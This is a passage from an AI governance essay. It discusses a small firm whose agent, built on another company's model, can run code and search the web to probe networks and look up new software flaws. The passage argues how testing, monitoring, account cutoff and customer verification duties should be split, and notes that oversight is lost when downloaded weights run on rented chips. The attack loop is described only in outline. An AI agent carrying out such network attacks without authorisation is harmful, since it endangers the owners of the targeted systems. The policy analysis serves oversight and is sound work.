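### A small firm using somebody else's model

The second case is harder, and Caparelli Piochi describes a very similar one. The underlying model scores below the danger level when testers ask it single questions. But the agent built on it can run code and search the web, so it can list the ways into a network, try an attack, read the result and look up newly published software flaws before trying again.

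In the table, the firm itself never has a duty. The EU's one-third rule for companies that modify somebody else's model doesn't apply, because the firm trains nothing, and lowering the fraction wouldn't make it apply.

The model's developer should do most of the testing. It can spread the cost over all its customers, while a thorough evaluation might cost the small firm more than it earns. It can also foresee most of what such firms will build. METR found little difference between competent scaffolds, so a developer that tests its model with good tools and a large budget should get a fair idea of what a six-person firm could achieve. It also serves the model, so it can watch for attacks and cut off an account.

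The firm still knows things the developer doesn't, especially who its customers are and whether they own the networks they want to test. It should have to verify both, keep records of what the agent did, and tell the developer if the agent turns out to be much more capable than the developer's published tests suggested. None of these duties depends on training compute. Heim and Koessler argue that most AI rules shouldn't depend on it either, and the EU already regulates high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, regardless of how much compute went into the model.

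This division of work no longer works if the firm downloads the model and runs it on rented chips. The developer can test the model before release, but afterwards it can't see the agent or switch it off. Only the firm can then supervise what it sells, and the company renting out the chips may be the only other business that knows the agent is running.
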